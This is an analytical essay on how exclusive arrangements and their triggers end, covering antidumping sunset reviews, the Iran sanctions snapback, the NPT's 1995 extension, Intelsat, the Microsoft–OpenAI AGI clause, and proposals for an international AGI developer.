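Commerce's test is hard for an exporter to pass. Commerce normally finds that dumping is likely if it continued at a margin above 0.5 per cent after the order, if imports stopped, or if dumping stopped and imports fell significantly. To pass, an exporter normally has to stop dumping and sell at least as much as before. Cato points out that this usually means raising the price without losing sales.

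This is harder because importers pay only an estimate of the duty when the goods arrive. If they pay 10 per cent and Commerce later sets the rate at 20 per cent, they owe the difference plus interest, possibly years later. Some importers stop buying rather than take that risk. The fall in imports then counts as evidence that the duty is still necessary. Moore (2002), in *Department of Commerce Administration of Antidumping Sunset Reviews*, calls this approach "mechanistic".

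The test is reasonable in some cases, because an exporter that sells very little at a fair price may well go back to dumping if the duty ends. But sales can also fall because the exporter has found better customers elsewhere, and the test does not distinguish between the two cases.

The Commission has more discretion, but it has to predict the future, so a producer that is doing well can still keep its duty by warning of a downturn. In April 2005 it voted four to two to keep duties on hot-rolled steel from Brazil, Japan and Russia, although American steelmakers had just had a year of record profits. Both sides accepted that the industry was doing well, but the majority thought the high prices and strong demand of 2004 would not last. The dissenters thought the industry had changed for good, partly because weak mills had closed and the remaining ones had lower costs.

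Under Cato's proposal, every duty would end after five years, with no review. If an industry filed a new complaint within a year, the Commission would have 45 days to make a preliminary finding on injury. If it found injury, the old duty would return while Commerce investigated. Producers would have to show that imports were hurting them or threatening to, which is easier to check than what would happen if the duty ended. But they could lose sales before the duty returned, and some would probably file on the first day.

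### Sanctions that return unless the Security Council acts

The United Nations Security Council had a similar problem in 2015, when it wanted to lift sanctions on Iran but be able to restore them quickly. Iran had agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and provided that the Council's sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 would end once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps.

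A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. If Iran had broken the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), avoids this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them.

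Under a procedure that became known as the snapback, any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt a resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

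| | Ordinary resolution | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the vote | Restore the sanctions? | Keep the sanctions lifted? |
| Needed to pass | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
| Result if the vote fails | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |
| Effect of one veto | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |

The snapback let a permanent member of the Security Council use its veto to restore sanctions on Iran rather than block them. After a complaint, the sanctions would return in thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The complaining state could also stop the process by telling the Council within that time that Iran had resolved the problem.

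Resolution 2231 also had an end date, 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. If the sanctions had not returned by then, the resolution and its snapback would end, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

### The votes of September 2025

The United States was the first to try the procedure, in August 2020. It had left the deal two years earlier. Most members of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant and could not use the procedure, and the sanctions did not return.

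Britain, France and Germany started the thirty-day process on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). France told the Council that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded all the deal's limits, while Iran denied any breach. The three countries had a strong reason to act when they did, because the thirty days for a complaint made after mid-September would not have ended before the resolution expired.

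The Europeans had offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the return of sanctions was the reversion point, and it was unpleasant enough for Iran that the Europeans could ask for a lot in exchange for more time. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors on 9 September, which Russia and China presented as real progress. France replied that Iran still had not disclosed the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Despite their bargaining power, the Europeans did not reach an agreement with Iran.

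On 19 September, the Council voted on a draft from South Korea, then its president, that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, and each member voted as it had on the first draft (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025)).

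The draft of 19 September got four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. But the result still depended on members voting on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than whether to restore them. If the nine members who voted against the draft had instead backed an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions, they would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. The snapback restored the sanctions without a new resolution, so neither country could use its veto to prevent this.

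Their remaining option was to argue that the process had never properly begun. Russia told the Council that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use the snapback. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the three European countries had also bypassed the deal's dispute procedure, which gives the parties 35 days to settle a complaint. On this view, a state can go to the Council only after that procedure fails.

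The wording of resolution 2231 supports the Europeans. It only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's dispute procedure, but says the Council "shall" vote once a participant complains. Britain argued that the resolution required only the complaint. That is a low standard for such a large consequence, because the complaining state only has to believe that the breach is significant. China had a fair political objection that the American withdrawal had undermined the deal and deprived Iran of its economic benefits, but the resolution did not make that a defence.

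Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. Britain said that every UN member would then have to comply. Russia's representative said "there will be no snapback" and that resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October, while Iran called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". Britain and Russia were each relying on a default in the same resolution. The UN sanctions ended for good that October on Russia's reading, but on Britain's they remain in force until the Council votes to lift them, which any permanent member can veto.

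## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Intelsat: decisions set for a date

Members of an arrangement can also set a date for deciding its future without fixing when it will end. Two international agreements of the 1960s did this while giving some states a privileged position in a new technology. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) accepted five states' possession of nuclear weapons, barred its other members from having them, and required a decision after 25 years on how long the treaty would last. Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, began under interim terms that favoured the United States and provided for new talks within about five years. The NPT's members eventually made the five states' position permanent, while Intelsat's members ended the American voting majority.

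### A choice of three durations

The NPT came into force in March 1970. *Text of the Treaty*, published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and countries that tested later could not qualify. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections. Article VI committed all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but set no deadline.

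The United States and the Soviet Union, the main drafters, wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* describes the resistance from other states. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice. Switzerland wanted a fixed term followed by a conference on renewal, arguing that states without nuclear weapons could not commit themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Italy and West Germany also wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force, according to Nielsen and Simpson (2004).

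The compromise, Article X.2, called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely, for one more fixed period or for a series of periods. The decision needed a majority of all the parties, counting those that stayed away. The conference could not end the treaty at once, but it could choose a single fixed period, after which the treaty would expire. Graham thought even a one-week extension would have been technically acceptable, though contrary to the spirit of the clause.

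The drafters did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority. In 1988 India, which had not joined, and Nigeria, which had, both told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham argued that it would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. Egypt had accepted the clause only on the understanding that it could not end the treaty after 25 years, and no country in the negotiations had claimed that it would. These facts are good evidence of what the negotiators intended. The treaty's wording supports Graham's argument less, because "extended" suggests that the treaty would otherwise end. Graham was also the top lawyer at the US arms control agency, and his government wanted the treaty to last.

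The gap mattered because the vote could split three ways. The treaty had 178 parties in 1995, so a decision needed 90 votes. If 80 states had wanted an indefinite extension, 60 a series of periods and 38 a single period, none would have passed. One expert in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) recalls that a relatively small group of opponents could have blocked any proposal.

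### The bargain of 1995

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, and 175 of the 178 parties attended. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005), co-written by the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, describes how Russia and the Western nuclear powers had lobbied governments beforehand for an indefinite and unconditional extension. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and North Korea's threat to leave the treaty had strengthened their case.

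Many developing countries feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons forever without being held accountable (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). Washington and Moscow had recently agreed to large cuts, but by some estimates the world still had more nuclear weapons than when the treaty was signed.

These countries could not easily threaten to let the treaty lapse, because a lapse would have hurt them too. In 1968 the US Atomic Energy Commission foresaw a world with as many as 28 nuclear powers. A 1993 workshop held by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Harvard University warned that if the treaty was extended only briefly or not at all, some technically advanced states might reconsider their decision not to build the bomb. The five nuclear powers would have kept their weapons, while a state without any might have faced a newly armed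 neighbour. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the reversion point, here the treaty's lapse, was worst for some of the states asking for concessions.

Indonesia and South Africa proposed a way out, which was to link the indefinite extension to new commitments. The conference adopted three decisions and a resolution as a package:

- The first decision strengthened the reviews that members held every five years, with preparatory meetings before each one.
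- The second set out principles and goals. Negotiators were to finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests by September 1996 and begin work on one about material for bombs, and the nuclear powers were to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut their arsenals.
- The third extended the treaty indefinitely.
- The resolution, which Arab states had long wanted, endorsed a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

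The third decision recorded that a majority for indefinite extension existed, so no state had to vote for or against it. Its preamble mentioned the other two decisions, but the extension did not depend on them, so the treaty would continue even if the nuclear powers broke their new promises. Graham had argued that the conference could not attach conditions without formally amending the treaty.

### What the other states gave up

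Critics have complained ever since that the non-nuclear states gave up their best leverage for unenforceable promises. Members would find it hard to set a new date for a decision, because an amendment needs the agreement of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. An individual member can still withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but only North Korea has tried.

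Later events partly support the critics. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in September 1996, but it has never come into force, and there is still no treaty on bomb material. The review conferences of 2000 and 2010 agreed on further steps towards disarmament, but those of 2005, 2015 and 2022 failed to reach consensus. The May 2026 conference also failed to reach consensus, and Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) puts the next in 2031.

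However, two of the four reviews before 1995 had also failed, even though the decision on extension was still ahead. The number of nuclear weapons has fallen by more than half since 1995, mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled Cold War stocks. The approaching date probably helped most just before the conference. As the vote approached, the United States decided to stop testing and negotiate a test ban, which Dhanapala and Rydell call crucial. A series of 25-year periods would have brought another deadline around 2020, but also renewed doubt about whether the treaty would survive.

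### Intelsat's interim terms

In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They accepted terms that favoured the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate later, by which time both sides expected Europe to be stronger. American negotiators wanted these interim terms to last as long as possible.

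The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which governments began signing in August 1964, gave each member a share of the votes equal to the share of the costs it paid. The American member was the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had created. It started with 61 per cent, while Britain had 8.4 per cent and France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each. COMSAT also managed the system.

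New members reduced everyone's share in proportion, but together they could take no more than 17 per cent. The American share, initially 61 per cent, could therefore not fall below 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61), so COMSAT, which held it, could win any ordinary vote alone. On fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, COMSAT also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the committee had not settled certain urgent matters within sixty days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, and COMSAT could then win with the support of those three countries alone.

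The agreement also set a timetable for its own replacement. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970, and these had to give every member a chance to help determine general policy. But the interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement took effect, even if the members missed the target date, so any delay prolonged the American majority.

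### The talks and the new agreement

The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a draft from the previous day, noted that the interim agreements did not cover the rights of members that might refuse to join the new organisation. The United States proposed keeping COMSAT as manager, at least for the time being, and creating an annual assembly of "low key importance", according to the briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*. By then Intelsat had some 69 members. According to an interview in the COMSAT History Project, they wanted an international organisation rather than one dominated by the United States.

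They also disagreed about rival systems. A US memo in the National Archives argued that Washington could not accept Canadian and European requests for separate domestic or regional satellites without endangering Intelsat. Australia and Japan proposed a compromise in 1970, and the conference agreed on a text in May 1971. The agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, three years after the target.

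| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 61%, and never below 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | COMSAT and members with another 12.5 points | Four or more governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three |
| Assembly with one vote per state | None | Yes |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
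| Separate international systems | No procedure | Possible after consulting Intelsat |

The voting rules appear in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but if only two other governors sided with it, the rest could outvote it under the second rule.

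The United States could have held out for longer, because the new agreement needed the approval of states with two-thirds of the old voting shares and the Americans had more than half. Forethought explains that Washington cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and had accepted from the start that it would lose influence later. Refusing would also have broken a written promise to allies whose cooperation it wanted, some of whom were learning to build their own satellites.

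COMSAT had a fixed six-year management contract, and its role ended on schedule in 1979. The agreement also set deadlines for studying and choosing a new management structure. The members had earlier replaced the interim terms three years later than planned, but those terms, unlike the contract, continued automatically.

### How competition ended Intelsat's position

The definitive agreement had no expiry date and still aimed at a single global system. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid causing it "significant economic harm". The assembly then had six months to give a non-binding recommendation.

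Even this weak procedure led to an argument about the default outcome. According to a State Department document from the negotiations, the American delegation thought that a proposal that failed to win two-thirds of the assembly automatically received a negative finding. The other reading was that a negative finding needed its own two-thirds vote. The difference mattered because the United States had told European ministers what it would do if the assembly found against them.

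Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then lost it because of new technology and changes in national policy. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, a European regional system launched its first satellite in 1983, and President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988. Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries to compete, and its rules against price discrimination meant it had to cut prices in poor countries too. After the Cold War ended, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win other countries' goodwill.

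The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, but part of its public purpose outlasted its privileged position. The amended treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, includes a "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation", which requires the private company to keep serving countries that depend on it.

### Treaties without a condition for ending

Finke, who recommends a fixed first period for an AI treaty, looked at how nine weapons and environmental agreements, including the NPT, can end. None states conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most of their provisions on ending cover withdrawal by a single state. The Paris climate agreement, for example, let a state give a year's notice of withdrawal once the agreement had been in force for three years.

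Some of the nine did have dates. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term with one possible extension of up to five years, and has now expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships until at least the end of 1936. Any party could end it for everyone on or after that date by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, so the treaty ended at the end of 1936.

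Finke's sample is small, with only nine treaties, chosen because they resemble a limit on AI. States can agree on conditions in other settings. Resolution 2231, for example, ended the earlier sanctions on Iran once inspectors had confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps. But those steps were specific and applied to one country, and it is harder to name a condition for ending a general ban on a dangerous weapon. If the five nuclear powers disarmed completely, the other members of the NPT would have even more reason to keep the ban.

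### Why the results differed

In both cases, a set date for a decision brought the members together. At the NPT conference, they could decide only how long the treaty would last, not which states counted as nuclear powers. In the Intelsat talks, they could change the votes, the management and the rules on rivals, and the interim agreement had already promised every member a part in making policy.

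The members also had different alternatives. A country that disliked Intelsat's terms could increasingly get the same service by building satellites or laying cables. Leaving the NPT or building a bomb would not make the nuclear powers disarm, and either could make a country's neighbours more dangerous. Time therefore strengthened Intelsat's smaller members much more than it did the non-nuclear states.

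William MacAskill's draft treaty on AGI is modeled on Intelsat's interim agreement. An interim agreement suited Intelsat's smaller members in the 1960s because they expected to catch up with the United States. But its terms stayed in force until they were replaced, so if the American lead had been growing, the United States would have had good reason never to agree to a replacement.

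## Microsoft and OpenAI: exclusive rights that were to end at AGI

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose some or all of its rights to the technology of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, if OpenAI built AGI. This was a capability trigger, a condition defined by what AI systems can do. The companies changed the trigger's terms in 2023 and 2025 and dropped it in April 2026, before anyone had used it.

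### A licence for technology short of AGI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and by 2019 it needed a lot of money for computing power. According to OpenAI (2019), Microsoft agreed that July to invest $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. To cover its costs, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

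The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, brought against both companies. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording comes almost directly from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which says AGI should benefit all of humanity. The clause was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*.

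OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) explains. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Court documents reviewed by GeekWire show that Microsoft also had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, because it had supplied 85 per cent of the investors' money.

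Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have kept after a declaration of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights would have been void, while GeekWire writes that it would have lost access to future models. The difference mattered because Microsoft was building products such as Copilot on the models it already had.

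### A hundred billion dollars of profit

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. According to a report in The Information, quoted by Willison, the companies agreed that year that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion.

The sum reflected OpenAI's unusual structure. In 2019 OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted at the time that such a high cap was "terribly constraining". Once the contract tied AGI to the cap, the clause worked much like the county's bridge monopoly, which ended when the company had its money back. Microsoft's plans from early 2023 aimed for a $92 billion return, according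 to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as the sum, but it suggests how much Microsoft might have lost from an early declaration of AGI.

Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of how intelligent a system is. A company could earn $100 billion over many years from a good chatbot that still needed constant supervision. Another could build a system that outperformed people at almost everything and show no profit because it spent all the income on building the next one. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate profits, so a system might have qualified before earning the money. Someone would then have had to forecast its profits, which would have brought back much of the uncertainty the financial test was meant to remove.

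The Decoder describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both. OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. It might therefore have built what most people would call AGI years before the system qualified under the contract.

Microsoft's access was also due to end in 2030. One source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by then, whether or not it counted as AGI. The Information later reported that a declaration of AGI could end access sooner. The later account is probably right, because in October 2025 the companies presented Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI as new.

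### A panel to check the declaration

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft could block the change, and an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing it by the end of the year. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. The companies reached an agreement on 28 October, after nearly a year of talks.

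Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The consequences varied from one right to another:

- Microsoft's licence would stay exclusive until AGI. So would the right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer OpenAI's API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the models.
- Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
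- Its rights to models and products would run through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI earlier.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

Only the research rights had both a capability trigger and an announced date on which they would end even without AGI. The companies gave no such date for the revenue share, so OpenAI might have kept paying indefinitely if the panel had never agreed that AGI had been reached. The published terms also included no provision for the panel to act before OpenAI declared AGI.

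Adding a panel took the final decision away from OpenAI but did not make AGI any easier to recognise. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. The article contrasts the billions of dollars that depended on AGI with a remark two months earlier by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was "not a super useful term".

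### Calendar dates replace AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. They said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that the definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026).

Two months later, the companies changed almost all of this. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that kept Microsoft's licence to models and products through 2032 but made it non-exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) concludes that the panel is gone and that OpenAI may never have to announce whether it has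 reached AGI.

| Version | Trigger | Who decides | Backstop date | What survives the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | None announced | Accounts differ |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | 2030 | Accounts differ |
| October 2025 | AGI, which OpenAI declares and a panel verifies | OpenAI, then the panel | 2030 for research rights; none announced for the revenue share | Rights to models and products through 2032 |
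| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | None based on capability | Nobody needs to | Fixed terms instead: 2032 for the licence, 2030 for payments | Microsoft's shares in OpenAI |

The payments still have a condition trigger. Like the tolls on the Severn bridges, they stop early if they reach the cap. Accountants can check that condition, whereas the one the companies dropped depended on a judgement about AI.

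### Why the trigger did not last

The original clause let OpenAI decide whether it had achieved AGI, though it had a large financial interest in the answer. If it declared AGI, it could keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft and sell it elsewhere. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The minister who could end the Severn concession also had an interest in the result, but the concession's target was a sum of money, and an arbitrator could settle disputes about it.

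OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI, probably because it depended on Microsoft for computing power and for consent to its restructuring. A doubtful declaration could also have led to years in court. But OpenAI could benefit from the clause without using it, since the threat of a declaration gave Microsoft a reason to negotiate.

The definition would have left room for dispute because it does not say how to measure "most economically valuable work", or whether the system has to beat an average worker or the best one. Suppose that desk jobs account for 40 per cent of a country's workers and 60 per cent of its wages, and that an AI system outperforms people at every desk job but at no manual one. The system outperforms people at most economically valuable work if that work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by the number of workers. The profit test avoided these questions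 mainly because it was based on profit rather than on a comparison with human workers.

The clause also became riskier for Microsoft as AI improved. Microsoft had given up very little in 2019 if AGI was never going to be built, but by 2025 it was selling products that depended on OpenAI's models and could lose access just as the models became most valuable. OpenAI had the opposite problem, because it would have to share revenue for longer if AGI took longer to arrive.

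Both companies could plan more easily with fixed dates. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, payments of £1 billion a year are worth £1.9 billion today if they stop after two years and £10.6 billion if they stop after fifteen. An investor who doesn't know when AGI will arrive, or when a panel will agree that it has, can hardly tell which figure to use. Payments that stop after five years are worth £4.4 billion, whatever happens to the technology. The April announcement promised "greater predictability", and the new terms provided it.

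### Amazon and the plan to go public

The trigger may instead have been dropped because of OpenAI's other deals. OpenAI arranged to use Google's cloud in the summer of 2025, and in November it agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon. Amazon's investment in OpenAI, announced in February, went further by making Amazon the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents.

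Microsoft insisted in the February statement that requests to OpenAI's models through "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory between requests, would have to run on Azure, even if they came from Amazon's customers. In March the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action, according to a timeline in *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon was the immediate cause of the April talks. The day after the amendment, Amazon announced that it would offer the models (Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026)).

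Microsoft had its own reasons to settle. It stopped paying OpenAI a share, 20 per cent according to The Information, of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as the exchange for giving up exclusivity. An analyst quoted in Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) thinks Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working with OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

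The dispute over Amazon explains the timing much better than any problem with the definition of AGI. The companies had reaffirmed the definition in February, and the dispute grew over the next eight weeks. It also explains why Microsoft gave up exclusivity, after which the AGI clause covered much less.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may explain why the payments stopped depending on AGI. Cloud deals do not explain it, because OpenAI could have sold through Amazon and still paid Microsoft until a panel verified AGI. Field reported in April that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and it filed confidentially in June, at a valuation of $852 billion (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Buyers of those shares would want to know how long OpenAI had to share its revenue, so the offering is partly a reason for wanting predictability, and the two explanations overlap.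 In both October and April, the companies changed the clause while negotiating over something more urgent than AGI.

### From a contract to a treaty

Microsoft and OpenAI were rich, had good lawyers and knew the systems unusually well, yet they never published a test of AGI that an outsider could apply. That is a bad sign for governments, which would know less about the systems and might trust each other less. But this does not prove that such a test is impossible. OpenAI never declared AGI, so no court had to interpret the definition and no panel had to apply it.

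Microsoft and OpenAI could also drop the AGI trigger as soon as they both preferred fixed dates. The clause had a public purpose, but the public had no say in removing it. Amending a treaty usually requires the consent of many more parties, as it does for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A capability trigger in a treaty would therefore be harder to remove, but also harder to fix if it were badly written.

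The contract mostly divided money, and a fixed date is a good way to end that kind of arrangement. The contract is a weaker guide to ending a monopoly that exists because a technology is dangerous, since the technology may still be dangerous on that date.

An international body with the sole right to develop AGI would also have the opposite incentive to OpenAI's. OpenAI had granted the exclusive right, so it stood to gain from declaring that AGI had arrived. The international body would hold the right, so it would gain from delaying the declaration. A panel would offer little protection if it had to wait for that declaration, as the panel in the October 2025 agreement apparently did. It would need the power to start an inquiry and test the systems itself.

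## Proposals for an exclusive AGI developer: how and when they would end

People who want one international body to develop AGI usually describe in detail what the body would do and who would control it, but they write much less about how its exclusive right would end.

### MAGIC and the treaty that followed it

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, is the most straightforward design for an exclusive AGI developer. It would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI models with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training. Member states would make their cloud-computing companies block anyone else's larger training runs.

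MAGIC has no expiry clause, but it does have a rule for its own progress. It would first build provably safe models that match existing ones, then slowly make them more capable. If it couldn't prove that its models were safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The ban on everyone else would stay in place whether or not MAGIC succeeded.

The one change that Hausenloy and colleagues expect is a lower limit, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If nobody changed the limit, after five years an outsider could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what had once taken 243 times as much. The monopoly would shrink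 without anyone voting to shrink it. Lowering the limit looks like routine maintenance, but it does some of the work of a renewal. (The erosion would probably be slower under a ban, since fewer people would be improving the algorithms.)

Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, soon drafted a way the arrangement could end. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban above the same limit, with an international agency to enforce it and study powerful AI. The ban "may be lifted" if the agency acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy AI at or above the human level. Members would review the limit at least once a year.

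This is a condition trigger without a backstop, and the agency would produce its own evidence. The word "may" also means the ban could continue after the agency met the condition. More seriously, the evidence would concern the agency's own abilities. If the agency showed that it could build AGI safely, a government could reasonably treat that as a reason to keep it as the only developer. The test for ending an exclusive right should be whether outsiders can work safely. For example, the agency might have to publish its safety methods, and the ban might end once two outside developers had passed the same inspection as the agency.

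Miotti's more recent *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) has a different emphasis. It argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

### Five years after AGI, or 2045

The philosopher William MacAskill wants a monopoly that is narrower and, at least on paper, temporary. Under the draft treaty that Forethought published in January 2026, members would need the international project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not do much to automate AI research. MacAskill wants "at least a short-term monopoly" so that the project can slow down, or pause for a few months at a time, while AI is improving very fast.

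Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. If it arrived in 2043, or never arrived, the deadline would be 2045.

MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. "Essentially all" avoids the argument over "most" in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, but "more cheaply" makes the answer depend on prices. A system that could do every job at twice the cost of human workers would not qualify, but it might qualify later just because chips had become cheaper. The definition is also so demanding that the project could transform much of the economy before the five years started.

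An expert committee would decide, "if necessary", when AI had crossed the line. The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee or whether it could start an inquiry without the project's consent.

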